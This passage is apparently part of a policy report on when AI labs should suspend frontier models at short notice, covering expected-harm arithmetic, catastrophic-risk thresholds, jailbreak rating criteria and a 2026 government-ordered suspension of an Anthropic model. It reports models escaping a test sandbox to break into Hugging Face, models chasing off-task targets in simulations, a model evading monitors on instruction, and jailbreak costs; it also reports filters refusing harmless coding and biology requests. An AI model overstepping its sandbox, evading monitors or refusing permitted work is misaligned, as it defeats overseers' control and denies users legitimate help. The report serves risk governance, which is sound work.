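Suppose the loss in the example were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, instead of $100 billion, and everything else stayed the same. The lab should then skip notice if the chance that the report is right exceeds about one in 15,000. It is hard to be that sure any report is wrong, so someone who wanted a model gone could get it cut off by describing a worse disaster. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides every other consideration.

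Part of the reply is that p and q should change along with H. A jailbreak that produces exploit code makes an expensive cyberattack more plausible, but is much weaker evidence that someone could bring down civilisation. A lab that raises H therefore has to re-estimate the probability of the larger disaster, which will usually be far lower.

This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the chance may fall less than the loss rises. A better safeguard against abuse is to require evidence about the particular model. A vague one-in-15,000 worry applies to every frontier model, so it can't justify switching off this one tonight. It might justify releasing none of them, but that is a different decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* similarly objects that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the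 industry. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if nearly every model has such jailbreaks, finding one does little to distinguish a dangerous model from the rest.

A fixed minimum for p would be simpler but would sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, there might be a well-supported one-in-1,000 chance that a model could help kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million per life. With the other inputs unchanged, the expected harm over 60 days would be $60 million, more than the $40 million that notice would save. With a 1% minimum, the lab would keep the model on anyway. When the case for acting depends mostly on the size of the possible loss, a short suspension makes more sense than permanent withdrawal, because the lab then risks $3 million on a false alarm instead of $50 million.

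### Defenders lose access too

The formula also omits any harm that the model prevents, for example by helping security teams repair their software. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that after the June order, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the US government to reverse it. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers because attackers can turn to foreign models, downloadable models or older techniques, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*.

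The lab can include this loss by adding it to the disruption costs that notice would avoid. In the earlier case where the announcement doubles misuse, the expected harm is $60 million. If defenders use the model to prevent $400,000 of damage a day, 60 more days of access would prevent $24 million of damage. Notice would then save $64 million instead of $40 million, making it the better choice by a small margin.

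But defenders can switch models as well. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories also argued that the problem Amazon found exists in other leading models. If those models are just as useful to attackers for this kind of work, they should be nearly as useful to defenders, who would then lose little from a suspension. The argument is stronger if defenders take longer than attackers to switch, which is plausible because a bank's security team, unlike a criminal, usually needs approval for a new tool. It also works if Fable 5 was better than its rivals at defensive tasks that the report didn't cover.

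The objection is strongest in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step in both attacking and repairing a system. Moussouris argues that nobody can remove the ability described in the Amazon report without making the model worse at fixing software. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. In biology, far fewer people need a model to help them make a pathogen more dangerous so that they can protect others from it. A lab could therefore reasonably be quicker to withdraw a model over a biological threat than over a cyber threat of the same expected size.

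### False alarms erode trust

If reports like the one in the example are right 5% of the time, 19 out of 20 are false alarms. A lab that permanently withdrew a model after each of those 19 would cost its users $950 million without preventing any harm. Three-day suspensions would cost them $57 million, which is much less but still a large loss for people who never see any danger.

Repeated false alarms may also make the next warning less effective, because staff start to assume that it is false too. O'Brien and colleagues call this the "boy-who-cried-wolf" issue. Customers may move to a company that never suspends its models, or to a downloaded model that nobody can switch off. A lab that suspends too readily could then have less influence over how people use AI, and its competitors would learn that caution loses business.

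O'Brien and colleagues propose matching the response to the strength of the warning. A weak signal would justify a mild step such as filtering certain answers, while a shutdown would need a much stronger one. The lab would record its false alarms and missed dangers and use them to adjust the thresholds. They also warn against overcorrecting, since a lab that demands too much evidence may fail to stop a real catastrophe. That failure would presumably damage trust far more than a few unnecessary suspensions.

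Customers are more likely to forgive a false alarm if it is short, but its length doesn't depend only on the test. On the day of the June order, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. The suspension still lasted 19 days, because Anthropic could not restore general access until the government lifted its order. At the example's rate of $1 million a day, 19 days would cost $19 million instead of $3 million. The real cost per day would probably change over time, because after a week or two many customers will have made an emergency move to another model and suffered most of the disruption of a permanent withdrawal.

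## How would a lab judge that a model poses a catastrophic risk?

A lab that wants to use the catastrophic-risk exception needs to know which harms are large enough to count and then judge, sometimes within hours, whether its model could really help cause one. Laws and company policies give figures for the size of the harm, although these differ by a factor of about a hundred. They give much less guidance on what evidence the lab needs.

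### What counts as catastrophic harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Under the full definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the model must also do one of three things:

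- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. The original act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 also used 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators in both states halved the figure to 50, so it shouldn't be read as a scientific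 boundary.

OpenAI uses a much higher bar for its own decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The current version dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still applied it to a new model in September.

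OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with SB 53 and partly to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. The EU uses the term "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines by broad effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no minimum number of deaths.

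| Document | People | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | In use, under revision |
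| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | In use |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | In use |

Under the two state laws, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A gang that used a model to find flaws in a power grid's software, and then directed the attack itself, would seem to fall outside the definition. This is close to what the US government feared in June 2026, so a lab that copied the state definition into its own exception could miss a central case. OpenAI's cyber category does not require the model to act without human oversight.

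Passing one of these thresholds does not by itself justify an immediate shutdown. In the earlier example, the report had a 5% chance of being right, and the daily chance of catastrophe if it was right was one in 10,000. If the loss were only 50 deaths, or $500 million at $10 million per life, the expected harm over 60 days would be $150,000, far less than the $40 million that giving notice would save. If the lab were instead certain of the report and put the daily chance at one in 100, the expected harm would be $5 million a day, and it should cut off access immediately. The thresholds are more useful for ruling out smaller harms, such as leaks of personal data, for which a lab has other remedies.

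### What could trigger the exception

A lab might discover that its model can do something dangerous, that a safeguard has failed, that the model has behaved harmfully on its own, or that people are misusing it. The table shows what a well-prepared lab could plausibly know at each stage.

| Trigger | Within hours | Within days | Only after weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly found dangerous capability | One successful demonstration | Repeat runs, comparisons with other models, expert opinions | Results on fresh problems and realistic targets |
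| Failed safeguard | Whether the reported technique works again | How many kinds of request it unlocks, and whether others have used it | How well a repair holds up |
| Harmful behaviour by the model | Alerts and logs of its actions | Which model acted, and whether the version on sale does the same in tests | Why it acted, and the full damage |
| Observed misuse | One account's requests and the model's answers | Linked accounts and possible victims | Whether the model's help made a difference |

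Capabilities take longest to establish. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused some internal work on its unreleased Astra model on 7 August 2026 because the model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability on OpenAI's scale. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September.

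OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) illustrates the work involved. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to write attacks on known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 more recently published flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

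A lab can't leave a dangerous model on sale for three weeks while it runs such tests. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. Before release, this mostly just delays the launch. The same rule could cut off millions of people from a model already in use because a test was inconclusive, so it fits a short suspension much better than a retirement.

A jailbreak report is usually quicker to check. The lab can replay the reported requests within an hour and try them on other models the same day. Measuring how many harmful requests a technique gets a model to answer takes longer, but automated testing has made it easier. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, the nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) describes combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It called an attack a universal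 jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though testing a basic set of known techniques can't rule out jailbreaks that use new ones.

The answers are also easier to check in some fields than others. Testers can run attack code on an isolated computer and see within minutes whether it works. Nobody can safely make a pathogen to check a set of instructions, so the lab has to ask experts whether the steps would succeed, and the experts may disagree.

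When a model causes harm by itself, identifying which model did it can take time. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models the week after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI first named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. By 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model. A lab deciding whether to suspend a public model would want to know on the first day which model was responsible.

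The lab would also need to know whether the version it sells would behave the same way. The models in the Hugging Face attack had reduced safeguards. OpenAI later built a simulated version of the test, with tempting targets outside the assigned task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, went after them in 56% of runs. OpenAI says its retrospective testing suggests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the real attack, though the company had a strong interest in that result. If the result is right, suspending those products would not have protected anyone.

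OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which it designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers instruct it to, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

A lab often has better evidence of misuse than of other risks, and less need to withdraw the model in response. It can check its logs for what a suspicious user asked and what the model answered, and close the account within minutes. Withdrawal makes sense when the lab cannot tell misusers from other users, or when misusers open new accounts faster than the lab can close them. The logs don't show what happened afterwards, however. A person who obtained dangerous instructions may be a novelist, a tester or a terrorist,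 and police can take weeks to find out which.

For all four triggers, quick tests are better at confirming a danger than at ruling it out. One working demonstration can establish that a model is able to do something, but a dozen failed attempts may only mean that the testers tried the wrong approach. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as the minimum a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares labs' policies, reports that they commonly include a commitment to avoid underestimating models in tests. Tests that ask a single question are especially unreliable because, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* explains, a model that refuses at first may give in later in the conversation.

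### How to rate a jailbreak

When the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, companies and governments had no common scale for the seriousness of a jailbreak. On 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted the order, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks the same technique unlocks.
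- Ease of weaponisation: how much skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

All four criteria correspond to parts of the earlier formula for skipping notice. Capability gain is close to m, the share of the risk that other models could not supply. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability affect q, the daily chance that someone succeeds. Breadth also raises q, because a technique that unlocks many tasks is useful to more attackers. None of the criteria measures H, the loss from a catastrophe, or the disruption from a withdrawal. A high score alone can't justify a sudden withdrawal, because a jailbreak could score highly by helping with several kinds of crime that are harmful but not catastrophic.

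Soon after it restored Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the scheme, which it had developed with partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models for cyber defence. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which uses nearly the same criteria and covers only cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, raters score each criterion from zero to three and combine the scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can change the rating. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised companies not to rely on the framework in the meantime.

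### Two invented reports

Suppose a lab receives two reports on the same morning. In the first, a researcher has persuaded its model to explain a flaw in one old program, which three weaker models also explain when asked. In the second, a text that anyone can paste into the chat makes the model help with several unrelated kinds of cyberattack, and people are already passing it around online. On the forum's scale, the lab might score them like this:

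| Criterion | Narrow report | Broad report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models do the same | 3: the model helps almost as if it had no safeguards |
| Breadth | 0: works on one program | 3: works unchanged for unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1: takes a skilled user many attempts | 3: works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | 0: only the researcher knows it | 3: copies are circulating |

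The narrow report is no reason to withdraw the model. The lab can confirm within hours that weaker models give the same answer, then repair the filter at its normal pace. It should still test variations of the technique.

The lab should act on the broad report the same day. It first replays the text to check that it works and that the model's answers are correct, since a jailbroken model may confidently give wrong answers. It then tries to block the technique. Anthropic says it will begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and does not mention withdrawal. A filter that recognises the circulating text might take only hours to build, but users can reword the text to get round it. If reworded versions still work that evening, the lab should suspend the model while it builds a better filter.

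A jailbreak that works for only one request would be harder to judge if the answer were a workable plan for releasing a deadly pathogen. It would score zero for breadth, and Anthropic rates most narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because narrowness limits the attacker. This makes sense for cybersecurity, where an attacker usually needs several steps and defenders can repair each flaw. In biology, a single good answer might be all an attacker needs, so a lab that used the same scale there should give breadth much less weight.

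Scores can also change quickly. If someone posted the narrow technique online, its discoverability score would jump from zero to three, but its total would stay low because the technique adds nothing to what attackers already have. If a dangerous technique known to only one researcher leaked the same way, a problem the lab had a week to fix could become an emergency.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

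How dangerous a model looks depends on what the lab chooses to compare it with. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum compare a model with everything now available, including other AI models. Under California's SB 53, information doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the public can get it from a source other than a large general-purpose AI model. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

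If a lab compares a model with everything now available, its standard loosens over time. SecurityBrief UK describes an example from Anthropic's draft involving Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that finds it today adds nothing because ordinary scanning tools find it too. The looser standard is reasonable for a flaw most companies have repaired. It is less reassuring for weapons, because dangerous help doesn't become safer when more models provide it.

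The right comparison depends on the decision. A lab or government deciding whether anyone should release models with a certain ability needs a fixed baseline like OpenAI's. Otherwise, each release would raise the baseline and make the next model seem less risky. In an emergency, the lab has to estimate what harm shutting off the model would prevent, which depends on what misusers could use instead.

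The other models have to be as useful to a misuser in practice, which depends on their safeguards as well as their abilities. FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for about $278. A misuser who loses access to a better-protected model may switch to one of these models. But if they are much worse at the task, withdrawing the stronger model still helps.

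Labs can also use marginal risk as an excuse not to act when they ought to act together. Suppose two labs' models give the same dangerous help and no other models do. Each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would achieve little, so both models stay available, although suspending both would remove the danger. A lab in this position should contact the other before concluding that it need not act.

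### Why capability alone is a poor trigger

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming that it was the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If capability alone had been enough to require cutting off access, OpenAI would have had to withdraw Astra the day it launched.

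OpenAI judged that safeguards reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and filters and monitoring add further protection. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. It acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

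Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show why a lab can't judge risk by capability alone. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners. A trigger based on what the underlying model can do would treat them identically, even though a stranger could do far more harm with Mythos 5 than with Fable 5.

A model's capabilities also change little after release, so a capability the lab knew about at release can't by itself create an emergency three months later. But people may suddenly find it easier to get past the safeguards, or the lab may discover an ability it had not tested for. Such a discovery may be reason enough to suspend the model, because the lab has built no safeguard against that ability.

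A model's rating still matters after a safeguard fails, because it helps the lab decide how quickly to fix the problem. A failed filter on a weak model may be a nuisance, but the same failure on a model like Astra could expose systems that millions of people use. A lab could reasonably take a week to repair the weak model but only a few hours to repair Astra. This approach works even if OpenAI was wrong about Astra's safeguards, as long as the company looks for failures and acts when it finds them.

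### Who can check a lab's judgment quickly

Most safety testing still takes place inside the companies, Business Standard reported in November 2026. The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with being unusually open about Astra, including about facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI set the Critical threshold, designed the scale and carried out the assessment, so outsiders cannot compare the rating with other companies' ratings. There are also doubts about who does this work within OpenAI. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage, says the company dissolved its Preparedness team and moved its duties to other groups ahead of a planned share sale.

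A lab's interests can also shape the rules for judging risk. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out that Anthropic began drafting standards for the whole industry just after the government had suspended its model. Anthropic's first criterion, capability gain, was also the basis of its defence of Fable 5. The criterion is still sensible, and rivals have since adopted it through the Frontier Model Forum. But those rivals also sell models, and they would all benefit from a scale that makes withdrawals rare.

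Government testers can respond fastest if they already know the model. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power to help test them. This could save days in an emergency, but it makes the testers depend on the company they are checking. Only a government can fully assess nuclear weapons risks, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

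Governments have their own interests. A government that has publicly ordered a shutdown will want the evidence to show that it was right, and an agency that uses a model for its own cyber operations may prefer to keep it running. CAISI belongs to the government that ordered the suspension of Fable 5. Its favourable view of the safeguards goes against that government's earlier position, so it would carry extra weight if CAISI stated it directly.

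Independent testers such as FAR.AI can start without the lab's permission, because they test models that anyone can buy. They also have an interest in promoting their results. FAR.AI announced its ranking in a press release, along with a safety standard it wants labs to meet. The start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But Gray Swan is also developing tests with Nvidia, which makes some of the models in the tracker. The partnership doesn't seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor, since an Nvidia model did worst on one of the main security tests.

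An outside tester can check a particular jailbreak within hours, but only if someone shares the technique. The lab could send it in confidence to two or three testers and ask them to try it on several companies' models. This would be the fastest way to check a claim that weaker models can do the same, and the testers would not need access to anything secret inside the lab.

Reports also need a way to reach the lab. Most labs exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it lets researchers report the same technique to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, where a week's delay in reading a report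 could matter most.

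## What happened when models were withdrawn at short notice?

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, three days after releasing them. It was complying with a US government order that it opposed, so the case is better evidence about the effects of a sudden withdrawal than about how well a lab judges catastrophic risk for itself. Developers have also pulled AI systems within days on their own initiative, but the best-known cases involved offensive, unreliable or overly flattering answers rather than a danger of mass harm.

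### From release to shutdown

Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic look for ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic estimates that this work took thousands of hours in total.

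Researchers at Amazon then found the technique that led to the order. Amazon resells Anthropic's models and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models.

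This version comes from people familiar with Amazon and makes the warning look almost accidental. According to Axios, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies also contacted the government. The names of those companies and what they said are not public. Any that sell competing models had an interest in the outcome.

Accounts of Friday also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without further details. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic could also have satisfied the government by fixing the jailbreak. The company did neither and received the order at 5:21pm.

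Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it, even inside the United States, so Anthropic would have had to block some of its own staff. The order did not bar American users, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

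Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, recorded the shutdown by running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and posted the results on his blog. The model last answered just before 9:58pm. A minute later the script received an error message directing him to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Willison had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01pm, so customers who were following the news had about an hour to prepare. Others may have learned of the suspension only when their software failed.

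### What worried the government

The government has not published the evidence behind its order. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials described the jailbreak only verbally. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials and people close to them.

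One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Any model that did would have to go through the administration, which wanted to make sure the government's own defences were strong enough. The official judged the risk by what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic judged it by what the Amazon technique had got Fable 5 to do. The two sides could therefore have disagreed about the order even if they agreed about every test result.

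The government also had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to Mythos. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, the company named in some reports, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

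The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, according to the same reporting. If so, Amazon's report may have given the government an opportunity to do what some officials already wanted. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic and the administration had also been in a political dispute. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) repeats a claim by an unnamed Axios source that Anthropic made matters worse by asking Katie Moussouris of Luta Security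 to review the Amazon report. The administration reportedly saw her as a "radical Democrat".

All this makes the order weaker evidence that the model was dangerous than a similar order from a government with no quarrel with Anthropic. It doesn't prove that the order was political, since officials could dislike the company and still be right about its model.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. By this account, the government issued the order only after giving Anthropic a chance to act voluntarily. Ninety minutes is enough time to replay a jailbreak and try it on a few other models, but not to find out what else the technique might unlock. A short voluntary suspension would have given Anthropic time to find out, but it would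 have interrupted a product the company believed was safe.

### Whether the Amazon report showed a real danger

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the flaws Fable 5 had found when Amazon's researchers asked it to fix code were minor and already known. After about two weeks of further work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic named other models that could identify the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Its first statement had not mentioned that Fable 5 also wrote code to exploit one of the flaws. The omission matters because working exploit code helps an attacker more than a description of the flaw does, although Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit.

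Anthropic also argued that the technique had not unlocked the abilities its safeguards are mainly meant to restrict. Fable 5's filters block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters may therefore yield only answers that would have been safe to give. Anthropic said Amazon's technique bypassed only this margin and allowed only routine defensive work.

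Outside experts mostly agreed. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. The security professionals who opposed the order wrote in their open letter that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

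These experts were not neutral, since Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer and many of the letter's signatories work for companies that sell AI or use it to find flaws. Their comparison with other models is still useful because anyone with access to those models can test it. It is unclear whether the technique could have unlocked something worse. Kahn notes that, by Moussouris's account, the technique had not unlocked Mythos's most powerful ability, which is to find several flaws and combine them into an attack without human help.

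Anthropic also had a way to check whether anyone had misused the technique. It requires Fable 5 customers' data to be kept for 30 days for jailbreak investigations, so it could have searched three days of requests for similar attempts. It doesn't report the result of any such search in its public statements. Finding no misuse would have been evidence that waiting a few more days carried little risk, although the search could have missed some.

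On the public evidence, the Amazon report alone did not justify a sudden withdrawal. The government may have had classified evidence or a broader, undisclosed worry about Mythos. If it did, it could have said so in general terms without revealing anything useful to attackers.

### The talks and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the administration, wrote that weekend that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had ended without an agreement. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current technology.

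On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in addressing the risks and allowed access for "certain trusted partners". Mythos 5 came back four days before the government cleared Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if officials worried more about who could use the model than about what it could do, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

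The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users of its own services on 1 July, and to customers of the large cloud companies soon after. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days, more than six times as long as it had been available before the withdrawal.

By then Anthropic had added its filter against the Amazon technique. When the filter stops a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and other models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If those tests were right, the filter did little to reduce what an attacker could learn from the examples in the report. It may still block variations that would have drawn more dangerous help from Fable 5, and it gave the government a specific change to cite when it lifted the order.

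The filter made Fable 5 less useful to legitimate users by blocking more harmless requests, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. Within days some users complained that the model had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. The new filter does not obviously explain the biology refusals, because Anthropic described it as a cybersecurity measure. Fable 5 already had biology safeguards at launch, and users may have noticed them for the first time.

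Anthropic blocked the technique, but Moussouris seems to have been right that doing so would harm defenders. The suspension therefore affected users even after access returned, because the product refused more of their work than before.

### What customers lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number of people who could use it, since few can have come to depend on it in three days. No one seems to have published a count of failed products, lost working hours or money spent on switching. Most of the evidence consists of warnings from lawyers and complaints from users.

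The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for software that still sent requests to either model, including internal tools and sales platforms. It emphasized systems that automatically adopt the newest model. A company with such a system could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday without anyone deciding to, and lost service on Friday. The law firm Steptoe gave professional users the broader advice to avoid letting anything critical depend on a single tool or model.

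The June case probably understates the harm from suddenly withdrawing a well-established model. Most customers had been using an older model the previous week and could go back to it, because Anthropic kept its other models running. They had saved prompts and test results for those models, and their staff still knew how to use them. A hospital that had relied on one model for a year would have none of these advantages if the alternatives had also been retired.

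Defenders who used Mythos 5 may have lost more than most users, since Anthropic had given it to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. Some of them regained access after two weeks, but the number of repairs the suspension delayed is unknown. The order did not name the older version, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said at the time that access to all its other models would not be affected, so some partners may have been able to continue their work with the older version.

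The damage to Anthropic is also hard to measure. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company told prospective investors that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm". In the same document, it warned of material revenue losses, but in connection with the Pentagon dispute in February rather than the suspension.

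The 19-day interruption clearly did not ruin Anthropic, so in hindsight Herrera and Nolan seem to have exaggerated when they called the export controls an existential threat to the company. At the time, Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. It was worth $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and later about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These figures can't show that the suspension was harmless, because many other things affect a share price. A lab that feared ruin from a short voluntary suspension might still find the outcome reassuring, although customers may be more forgiving when a government is to blame.

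### Effects on allies and other labs

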